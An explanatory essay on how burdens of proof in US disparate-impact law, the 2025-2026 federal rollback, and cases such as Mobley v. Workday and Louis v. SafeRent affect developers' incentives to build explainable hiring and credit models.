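# How burdens of proof in discrimination law affect whether developers build explainable models

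## Burdens of proof, disparate impact and explainable models

A burden of proof is a rule about who has to prove what in a lawsuit, and so who loses when nobody can prove it. Discrimination law divides these burdens between the person who complains of unequal treatment and the employer, lender or landlord who made the decision. The division matters more as companies use statistical models to make these decisions, because some models are so complex or so secret that neither side can explain how they reach their results.

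Suppose a woman applies to be a shift supervisor at a warehouse. The warehouse company (the deployer) rents a scoring model from a software vendor (the developer). The model gives her 41 out of 100, and the company interviews nobody below 60. She asks why she scored 41, but the recruiter sees only the number and doesn't know. The vendor's engineers can't explain it either, because the model weighs several thousand features of a CV at once. She suspects that the model marks women down, but neither she nor the company can show whether it does.

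A court would still have to rule for either the plaintiff or the company. The plaintiff loses if she must prove how the model works. But if the company must prove that the score identifies good supervisors, it may well lose, and its managers then have a reason to ask for a model they can defend next time.

That reason may not be strong enough to change what developers build, partly because knowing why a model decides as it does is different from knowing how its decisions affect women, Black applicants, older applicants or any other group that the law protects. A company can have either kind of knowledge without the other, and a legal rule that rewards companies for having one may give them no reason to seek the other.

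### Who must prove what

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point, and a party that offers none loses on that point without further argument. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court. In most American civil cases, that means showing that a claim is more likely true than not, so the party with the burden wins only if the judge, after hearing all the evidence, puts the probability above 0.5, and it loses a tie. Ties are unusual when there are witnesses and emails, but when the dispute is about how a model that nobody understands works, the evidence may be so thin that the allocation of the burden decides the case.

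A burden of persuasion is also much more expensive to meet than a burden of production. The warehouse company could probably meet a burden of production with a statement from the vendor that the score reflects experience relevant to supervising. To meet a burden of persuasion, it would normally want a validation study, which shows that a selection tool measures or predicts what the job requires.

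Courts have two other ways to decide a point when direct evidence is missing. Under a presumption, once a party proves one fact, the court treats another as proved unless the opponent rebuts it. An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court draws against a party for withholding, destroying or never keeping evidence. If the company wiped its scoring logs after the applicant complained, a judge might allow the jury to assume that the logs would have helped her.

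### Intent and effect

What the applicant has to prove depends on the kind of discrimination she alleges. Disparate treatment, which Europeans call direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office issued with thirteen other states in September 2026, gives the example of a policy that women cannot be police officers. Disparate impact, which is similar to indirect discrimination in Europe, means that a neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. It does not require intent to harm. If the warehouse model subtracts points for career breaks, and far more women than men have taken them, the applicant may have a disparate-impact claim even though no one at the company or the vendor considered sex.

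Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, a disparate impact claim has three steps. The worker must first prove that a particular practice causes a disparity. This is her prima facie case, which she must make before the employer has to answer. The employer must then prove business necessity, meaning that the practice is related to the job and serves a real need of the business. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by proving that it refused a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that would have served the same need with a smaller disparity. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and weakened it in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), and Congress wrote the present test into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

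The facts of *Griggs* are close to the warehouse case. Duke Power, a utility in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had never checked whether either requirement was related to the work. A unanimous Court held that good intentions were no defence. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Court also allowed the worker to point to an alternative. Courts later recognised the theory under fair housing and equal credit laws, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

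In *Wards Cove*, a case about salmon canneries in Alaska, the Court voted five to four to reduce the employer's duty at the second step to a burden of production, leaving the worker with the burden of persuasion throughout. In 1990, the vendor's plausible statement would therefore have been enough to meet the employer's burden, and the applicant would have had to prove her case without access to the model. Congress reversed this in 1991 by giving the employer the burden of persuasion on business necessity. Now, if the evidence on whether the score relates to the job is evenly balanced, the company loses on that issue. The applicant benefits from this only if she has already proved a disparity.

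Lawyers also use "burden-shifting" to describe the test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), which applies to intentional discrimination rather than disparate impact. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil-rights activist. When he reapplied, the company rejected him, citing his part in illegal protests against it. The Court set out a way to prove intent without direct evidence. The worker first shows that he belongs to a protected group, applied for a job he was qualified for, and was rejected, and that the employer kept looking for people with his qualifications. This raises a presumption of discrimination, which the employer can rebut merely by producing evidence of a legitimate reason. The worker, who bears the burden of persuasion throughout, must then persuade the court that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination.

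In the warehouse example, the company's answer would be simply that the applicant scored 41. To win, she would have to show that somebody used the score as a cover for bias against women, and a recruiter who sees only a number is unlikely to have done that. An opaque model may therefore help a defendant in a case about intent. However, in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) the Court required the employer's reason to be clear and specific enough for the worker to contest it, and a bare score arguably isn't. Still, the applicant usually has a better chance with a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof of intent.

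### Why nobody can explain the score

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016, and any of them could explain the applicant's difficulty. The vendor may be keeping the model secret to protect it from competitors or from applicants who would game it. The model may be open to inspection and fairly simple, but written in code and statistics that the applicant, the recruiter and the judge have never learned to read. Or it may be too complex for anyone to follow, including its engineers.

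The remedy depends on why a model is opaque. If a vendor keeps the model secret, a court can order the vendor to disclose it, under a confidentiality order if necessary. If people lack the training to understand it, an expert witness can explain it. Neither remedy does much about complexity, because even an expert who can see all of a neural network's millions of weights can't say in ordinary terms why it gave an applicant a score of 41. When a defendant says a model "cannot be explained", a judge has good reason to ask whether the obstacle is secrecy, lack of training or complexity, since only complexity is a property of the model itself.

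Developers can avoid complexity by building an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output, such as a points table or a short decision tree. Or they can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the decision. One common technique makes many slight changes to the inputs and records how the score changes. If removing a career break from a CV raises the score from 41 to 58, the software lists the break as a main reason. This can be informative, but unlike a points table, which shows the exact calculation, it only estimates how the model behaves around one CV, and two such techniques can list different reasons for the same score.

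But even a perfect explanation of one decision doesn't show how the model treats groups. Suppose the woman applies to two warehouses, Northside and Harbour.

Northside scores applicants with a points table. An applicant gets one point for each year in the most recent job, up to five, two points for a forklift licence, and three for having no employment gap longer than six months in the past five years. Applicants need seven points for an interview. A woman with four years in her last job, a licence and a ten-month gap gets 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 points, and she knows precisely why she missed by one point. But Northside has never recorded applicants' sex, so nobody there can say whether the gap rule excludes more women than men.

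Harbour runs every CV through a neural network and records the results by sex. Last year 200 women and 200 men applied, and 60 women (30%) and 100 men (50%) got interviews. Women's success rate was therefore three-fifths of men's. No one at Harbour can say which features of the CVs produced the difference.

The applicant can start a claim against Harbour from the company's own figures, and Harbour then has to justify a score it doesn't understand. Northside could defend its table line by line, but she may never be able to make it do so, because she can't easily prove a disparity nobody has measured. A rule that penalised opacity would put pressure on Harbour but not on Northside, even if Northside's table were harsher on women.

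### Where disparate-impact claims stand in December 2026

In the United States, the ability to bring a disparate-impact claim now depends heavily on who is suing and under which statute. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He instructed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Trump's Executive Order*, adds that he pushed agencies to ask courts to lift consent decrees and injunctions that the government had won on the theory. An executive order binds agencies, but it cannot amend a statute or stop a private person from suing.

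The administration's central objection is constitutional. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order describes disparate impact as a theory under which differences in outcomes indicate unlawful discrimination, and argues that it violates equal treatment because it makes institutions adopt race-oriented policies to rebalance those outcomes. The order, which Ballotpedia reprints in *Executive Order* (2025), contrasts "equality of opportunity" with "equal outcomes". Other parts of the government have since adopted this reasoning, including the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in a June 2026 opinion on Title VII. Justice Antonin Scalia raised the concern before Trump took office, writing in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about firefighters' promotion exams, that the Court would sooner or later have to reconcile disparate impact with equal protection.

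Critics reply that the White House summary misdescribes the law. The fourteen attorneys general stress that the statutes prohibit only unjustified disparities, that looking at effects can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination, and that neither a president nor an agency can rewrite what Congress enacted. They are right about the description, because the summary leaves out the justification step of the three-step test, under which a disparity alone has never been enough to make an employer liable.

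The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on who would win at trial. A company that fears the cost of litigation may adjust its results by race so that nobody can make out a prima facie case, or it may drop requirements it can't justify, as the *Griggs* Court intended. The constitutional dispute depends more than either side tends to admit on how companies actually respond, which is a question of fact.

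#### The federal retreat

Within about a month of the order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar claims, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. In June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination. Its only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected, citing the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions and the biases they can contain.

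In October 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat arrest and conviction records. It also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the decades-old guidelines that help employers check their hiring practices for unintended discrimination, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On December 8 it voted to stop requiring companies to report their workforce demographics, as the Associated Press reported in *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026).

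The Justice Department rewrote its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, in late 2025. The Education Department followed in July 2026, when it stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). These changes have a greater effect than the EEOC's because private plaintiffs have had no right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so nobody can replace the agencies in federal court. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the agency's argument that such cases exceed its authority and push companies towards decisions based on race.

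The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulations. It has also begun investigating lenders over efforts to reduce racial disparities. In November, a coalition of states wrote to the bank Wells Fargo to oppose a HUD probe into its programmes for expanding homeownership among households of colour, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices*, 2026). A lender that studies its results by race and acts on them now has to consider the risk of a federal investigation as well as private lawsuits.

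#### Credit and Regulation B

The largest change in legal text concerns credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and Regulation B details its requirements. From 1977 the regulation contained an "effects test" taken from *Griggs*. Under its official commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate impact.

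On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective July 21, that deletes the test and states that it does not apply under the Act. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and so does the deliberate use of stand-ins for race or sex, as the law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. But under the new commentary, the prohibition covers a neutral criterion that works as a proxy only if someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people. A model that learns during training to reconstruct race from shopping habits, without anyone intending it to, would appear to fall outside the prohibition.

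The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the provisions the CFPB left unchanged include record retention and adverse action notices, which tell a refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal. Federal credit regulation therefore still requires a lender to give some explanation for a refusal, but it no longer treats an unjustified disparity between groups as a violation. A lender could fully comply using a well-explained model whose effects on groups nobody had measured, which is Northside's position.

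The CFPB said it was following the wording of the statute, writing that "the need to align Regulation B with ECOA's statutory language is paramount". NCLC answers that regulators and courts, under administrations of both parties, had read the Act to cover disparate impact for fifty years. It adds that a Senate report from the 1970s shows Congress had *Griggs* in mind, and that Congress amended the Act several times without changing that reading.

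The critics' argument is weakest on the text of the credit statute. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act largely because that act's wording refers to the consequences of an action. The credit statute has no obvious equivalent. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the question will reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

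Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy, and two firms that test lending models for disparities, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the parties will file briefs until January 12, 2027 under Judge Beryl Howell's schedule, so lenders are working under the amended regulation in the meantime. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

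#### What a private claimant can still use

The rejected supervisor can still sue the warehouse under Title VII, because Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into the statute and has not removed it. Epstein Becker Green thinks the publicity could even bring more private claims. But the supervisor has lost the help of the EEOC, whose investigators can demand a company's hiring data before a lawsuit begins. That may have been the most useful thing the agency could offer someone who faces an opaque model and has no figures on other applicants.

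The Fair Housing Act supports disparate-impact claims whatever HUD does with its regulations, because *Inclusive Communities* interpreted the Act itself. NCLC notes that the Act also covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. Borrowers are in a much weaker position with car loans, credit cards and other personal credit, because the CFPB's regulation is against them and they would have to persuade a judge that it misreads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Judges are free to agree with them, since the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

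Her other option is state law, where several states have been strengthening disparate-impact protections as the federal government retreats from them. California and Massachusetts already allowed disparate-impact claims in employment. New York expanded its disparate-impact law in December 2025, and its financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill to step up enforcement in lending and housing. Trump's order had already told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules, as the National Association of Realtors notes in *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

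New Jersey has gone furthest on burdens of proof. On December 15, 2025, its Division on Civil Rights adopted a disparate-impact rule that covers employment, housing, home lending and other areas, and includes provisions on automated decision-making tools. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on September 3, 2026. In *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, Romero (2026) reports the lenders' complaint that a challenger may rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and that in housing and home lending the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. Title VII puts that burden on the worker. The association argues that its members' safest response would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. No judge has yet ruled on the challenge.

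## Proving that an opaque model causes a disparity

Under Title VII, a worker must first demonstrate that her employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k)). Title VII defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. She must prove that the practice has this effect, but not why. She can therefore sue over a model nobody understands, and this first step gives developers little reason to make their models understandable.

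### What the numbers can prove

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a neural network from a vendor and uses it to decide which applicants for trainee manager get an interview. In one year, 2,000 people apply.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,200 | 360 | 30% |
| Group B | 800 | 168 | 21% |

The quickest check is the four-fifths rule, from the hiring guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 and the EEOC now wants to withdraw. It divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, and a result below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Here 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, so the chain fails the check. The EEOC applied the same rule to hiring software in guidance it issued in 2023 and removed from its website in early 2025.

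The four-fifths rule ignores how many people applied. If 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 2 of 10 from another get interviews, the ratio is 0.67, which fails the rule, yet one more interview would make the rates equal. With 50,000 applicants in each group and rates of 30% and 29%, the ratio is 0.97, which passes, although chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the Four-Fifths Rule*, conclude that the rule will often flag practices that don't need a closer look and miss others that do. Courts deciding whether a worker has a prima facie case therefore also look at statistical tests.

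The usual test is how often chance alone would produce a gap this wide. The model selected 528 of the 2,000 applicants, or 26.4%. If group membership made no difference, the two groups' rates would still differ a little from year to year, with a standard error of √(0.264 × 0.736 × (1/1,200 + 1/800)), or about 0.020. The actual difference of 0.09 is about 4.5 times that (z ≈ 4.5), and chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about once in 130,000 tries. The chain's gap is well above the two or three standard deviations beyond which the Supreme Court indicated, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), that a difference is suspicious.

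A statistically significant gap can still be small, so the worker's expert will also want to show its size. At group A's rate, the model would have selected 240 people from group B. It selected 168, a shortfall of 72. Using the overall selection rate of 26.4% instead gives a shortfall of 43, and the two sides may argue over which figure the court should use to calculate back pay. With either figure, nobody can identify the additional people who would have been selected.

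All of this comes from the four counts in the table, so the expert could do the same calculation for a points table, a neural network or a recruiter reading paper CVs without knowing how any of them reaches a decision.

The chain's most promising reply is also about data. Suppose the job requires a year's experience in a shop, 900 applicants from group A and 480 from group B have it, and the model selects only from them. The selection rates become 40% and 35%, their ratio rises to 0.875, and z falls to 1.8. This leaves little of the case against the model, although the worker could challenge the experience requirement instead. Under the statute, an employer that proves its practice doesn't cause the disparity need not prove business necessity. Morenoff (2026) notes that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel proposed changes to the Title VII test in June 2026, including stricter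 proof of causation from workers.

### One practice or many

Most hiring systems have several stages. The supermarket's software might extract skills from a CV, score them against the job description and rank the applicants before a recruiter interviews people from the top of the list. The worker generally has to show which stage causes the disparity. The Supreme Court required this in *Wards Cove*, and Congress kept the requirement in 1991 when it overturned other parts of the decision.

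Looking at one stage at a time can help a plaintiff. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates who had passed than of the white candidates who had, so the final result looked balanced. The Court held that this did not excuse the test. So an employer whose model screens out too many women can't defend it by having recruiters favour the women who remain.

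Under the exception in subsection (k)(1)(B)(i), a court may treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the worker can demonstrate that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". Congress told courts to consult a single memorandum for the history of this provision, and the memorandum gives an example from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds, and it defended both rules as measures of strength. Under the memorandum, a court may analyse such rules together because they are functionally integrated parts of the same test.

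A neural network could count as one practice even without the exception. In *Griggs*, the plaintiffs did not have to identify which questions on the aptitude tests Black applicants got wrong more often, because the test was the practice. By the same reasoning, a model that turns a CV into a score is one test, however many features it weighs. This seems the better reading, and the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case on hiring software, has so far treated the vendor's tools this way. No appeals court appears to have settled the question.

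An employer might argue instead that each input is a separate practice, so a worker who challenges the model must show which input, such as the career-break feature or the postcode, produces the gap. She would then need the exception, which would require her to prove that nobody can separate the inputs.

Experts could easily disagree about that. An engineer can delete an input, retrain the model and measure the disparity again, which is arguably separation for analysis, but this test can mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose the supermarket's model uses both career breaks and part-time work, and the two usually occur together. Deleting either one raises group B's selection rate only from 21% to 22%, because the model then gives the other more weight. Deleting both raises it to 29%. Neither input causes much of the disparity by itself, although together they cause nearly all of it. In a network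 with thousands of overlapping inputs, there may be no single feature that accounts for the disparity.

These two readings create different incentives. If the model is one practice, a developer neither gains nor loses at this step by keeping it inseparable. If each input is a practice and the exception applies, inseparability hurts the employer, which must justify the whole model. An employer with a points table could instead show that only the career-break rule causes the gap, defend or drop that rule, and keep the rest.

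The danger is that a court will treat every input as a separate practice but apply the exception for inseparable inputs narrowly. The worker has to prove inseparability, yet she knows less about the model than anyone else in the case. If the vendor refuses to reveal its design, she may be unable to prove either that one feature is responsible or that the features can't be separated. The vendor's secrecy would then matter more than the model's complexity, and a vendor that cared only about winning would do best to say as little as possible about how its product works.

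### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

The statistical part of the case should be simpler against a model than against a group of managers. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that an investigator can run a complex algorithm to see what it does, even though nobody can work that out by reading its code. She can change one feature of an application and see whether the score changes, but she cannot run the same test on a manager's memory of why he rejected someone.

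They also distinguish two algorithms that people tend to confuse. The screener scores applicants, and the trainer is the procedure that builds the screener from past data to predict some outcome. An investigator with access to both can ask whether a gap comes from the outcome the developers chose, the inputs they supplied, the way they trained the model, or differences between groups that existed before anyone applied. For example, if the supermarket's vendor trained its model to predict which trainees past managers promoted, the scores may reflect those managers' prejudices. A court could examine the choice of outcome without understanding the network's weights.

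Kleinberg and colleagues say all this depends on rules that require developers to store the algorithm's components, including the training data, and make them available for examination. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, a September 2026 essay by Kim and Eisler in the *Stanford Law Review*, goes further and argues that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it was written for. It gives three reasons.

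Kim and Eisler first point to consistency. A manager may judge the same CV differently at different times, but a model applies the same criteria with the same weights to everybody, so patterns in its results are easier to detect. Even a language model with some randomness in its answers has stable averages. Kim and Eisler cite a study in which several such models assessed about 361,000 CVs and showed consistent differences by race and sex.

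They call the second property replicability, meaning that an investigator can rerun the model on the same applicants' data or on altered data. This makes the model easy to identify as a particular practice. They contrast the model with the pay and promotion decisions in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), which Wal-Mart had left to thousands of local managers. The Supreme Court found nothing common in how the managers had made those decisions, and it stopped about 1.5 million women from suing as a class.

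The third, flatness, is their answer to the complaint that models are black boxes. A manager's decision mixes explicit criteria, workplace culture, mood and unconscious bias, any of which might produce a disparity on its own. A neural network may have billions of parameters, but it is one process with defined inputs and a defined output. They argue that the network's opacity is irrelevant at this stage because the prima facie case depends on results.

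Others have been much less hopeful. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst described in 2016 how a model can reproduce past discrimination through its training data and proxies, without anyone intending it. In 2017, the law professor Pauline Kim (not the essay's co-author) called disparate-impact doctrine "a poor fit" for data-driven hiring. Ifeoma Ajunwa argued in 2021 that opacity and trade-secret protection obstruct people bringing these claims.

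Some of this disagreement is about later steps. Barocas and Selbst were especially worried that an employer could justify a biased model just by showing that it predicts well, and clear selection rates don't resolve that worry. The two camps disagree less about the first step than they seem to. Kim and Eisler admit that their theory has not produced a wave of successful lawsuits. They say this is because applicants often don't know that an algorithm screened them, and those who do know see only their own result. A Reuters story that Claims Journal ran as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) likewise reported experts' view that there have been so few cases partly because applicants don't know about the software, although surveys find that more than 80% of American employers use it.

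Kim and Eisler call these barriers "informational, not legal". The distinction is hard to maintain, because legal rules determine who must collect the information and who must disclose it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Ajunwa's point about trade secrets is also about legal rules that keep information secret.

Consistency also has limits. A model that a vendor retrains every month is consistent only between updates, and nobody can rerun the version that rejected a particular applicant unless someone kept it. Employers may also switch features on and off or set their own cut-offs, so the hiring process around the supermarket's network may be as messy as Wal-Mart's even if the network itself is flat in Kim and Eisler's sense.

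Some proposals address the shortage of information directly. Testers could submit fictitious applications, as fair-housing groups have long sent people to pose as renters. Regulators could get the right to audit aggregate results, and employers could have to report the outcomes of algorithmic decisions by protected group. Testing has some precedent in employment. The EEOC's case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which settled for $365,000 in 2023, began after a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview, which revealed the difference in treatment without access to the code. The reporting proposal now seems less likely to be adopted, since it is modeled on the workforce report that the EEOC voted to abolish in December 2026.

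### What claimants knew in four cases

The lawsuits over opaque screening tools suggest that claimants can survive a motion to dismiss with very little knowledge of the model, because a complaint needs only facts that make the claim plausible. Claimants need more than that to prove the claim at trial.

#### A known ingredient: *Louis v. SafeRent*

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher that would cover much of her rent. She had a reference from a landlord of many years. The tenant-screening company SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended declining her application, without saying how it calculated the score.

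Louis and another applicant sued in 2022 under the Fair Housing Act and state law. They did not know SafeRent's formula, but they knew that it used credit history and alleged that it ignored the value of a voucher. They also cited published figures showing that Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores on average. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the housing claims go ahead. At that stage she accepted the use of credit history and the racial gap in credit scores as enough, without an explanation of how the score worked or data on how SafeRent had scored applicants of different races.

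SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. The company must restrict its use of scores and accept-or-decline recommendations for applicants with vouchers for five years. If it develops a new score for them, an outside organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it. The settlement did not require SafeRent to adopt a model that applicants could understand.

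#### A survey: *Huskey v. State Farm*

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer State Farm in 2022 after delays over a storm damage claim. She alleged that its automated fraud-detection system sent Black customers' claims for extra checks more often. She had no access to the software or State Farm's records.

Her lawyers used a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. Black respondents were 39% more likely than white respondents to have had to send in extra paperwork. The complaint also cited research on how machine-learning tools, particularly those for fraud detection, become biased. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the fair-housing claims but allowed a third, over discriminatory terms and services, to proceed. The survey provided some evidence of a disparity, and the research plausibly linked it to an algorithm that the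 plaintiffs had never seen.

This is a clever way to get outcome data without the defendant's help, but it probably won't work as well in hiring. An insurer's customers know which company handled their claim and remember sending in receipts, while rejected job applicants may not know that software scored them or whose software it was.

#### A configurable filter: *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*

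In 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move her disabled son Mikhail into her flat in Connecticut. CoreLogic's screening product, CrimSAFE, reported to the landlord that he had a disqualifying record. The landlord's staff couldn't see the record, which was a shoplifting charge that had never led to a conviction.

CrimSAFE was opaque because CoreLogic kept details from the people using it, not because it was especially complex. Landlords chose categories of offence and how many years to look back, and the software matched records against those choices. In 2019 Judge Vanessa Bryant refused to dismiss the case, accepting general statistics on racial gaps in criminal records as a sufficient allegation of disparity. The Supreme Court had earlier relied on general statistics in *Dothard*, using national figures for height and weight to show that Alabama's rules excluded about 41% of women and under 1%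 of men.

After a trial, however, the judge ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims in 2023. She found that the landlord had set the criteria and made the decision, so CoreLogic had not made the flat unavailable. By then the Arroyos knew how the filter worked, but this helped CoreLogic because it showed that the landlord had chosen the rules.

#### A hundred rejections: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through hiring software that Workday supplies to thousands of employers, and that he was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, issued in July 2024 by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest account yet of what a person must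 know to begin such a case.

Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, but Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers hand it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants. She said a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the program to filter out everybody over forty, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Mobley's complaint alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, which would make Workday an agent.

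CoreLogic won largely because its customers had set the rules in a simple filter. A vendor worried about liability might therefore let each customer choose simple, visible criteria instead of building a model that learns its own. That would make the software easier to understand and move the legal risk to employers, but it might not help the applicants those criteria exclude.

Lin needed no detail about the model for any of the three parts of the prima facie case. She accepted "algorithmic decision-making tools" as the particular practice, and rejected Workday's objection that the tools varied between customers, because rejections across so many industries suggested a common component. For the disparity, she relied on Mobley's success rate of zero, which she compared to a hundred similar applicants all being rejected by one employer. For causation, she also relied on the timing of the emails.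 Mobley had applied for a job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggested that no human had read his application. She also cited his allegations about biased training data and research on other hiring algorithms.

Mobley's hundred rejections are weaker evidence about a group than one rejection each of a hundred people would be, because he sent roughly the same history to every employer. If the software is as consistent as Kim and Eisler maintain, it may have marked him down each time for the same feature of his CV, and that feature may be unrelated to his race, age or health. The rejections were enough for a complaint, where the judge had to take his allegations as true, but they would be weak statistical evidence at trial.

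Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had offered no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, and awareness of the effects was not enough. She let him bring the claims again if discovery produced evidence of intent.

On May 16, 2025, the case grew much larger. The federal age-discrimination statute lets people opt in to a collective action if they are "similarly situated". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed notice to applicants aged forty or over whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended. The "unified policy" that connected them was the recommendation system itself. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with a job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In Lin's view,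 whether the system has a disparate impact on older people could be decided for all the applicants together, even if employers gave the scores different weight.

This phrase gives only limited support to Kim and Eisler, who use it to argue that an algorithm is one identifiable practice. Lin was applying a lenient test and wrote that Mobley had "substantially alleged" a unified policy. She expressly left Workday free to show later that its system doesn't operate in a unified way.

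Workday, meanwhile, argued that the age claim had no legal basis because the statute allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by applicants. Two federal appeals courts outside California have taken this position. The charitable arm of AARP, which represents older Americans, asked to oppose this argument in February 2026, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). The age claim was still pending in autumn 2026.

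By then the plaintiffs had added sex discrimination claims and claims under California law. On June 22, 2026, Lin let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also kept a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. Workday told Reuters that its technology considers only job qualifications and that the company rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

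None of these rulings required the plaintiffs to show how the tools work, or even how they affect applicants of different ages. That changed in November 2026. In filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability, and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the great majority of them. It also describes the challenged features as three products that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer can configure or leave off. This repeats the earlier argument about particular practices, but now there is an evidentiary record to support it.

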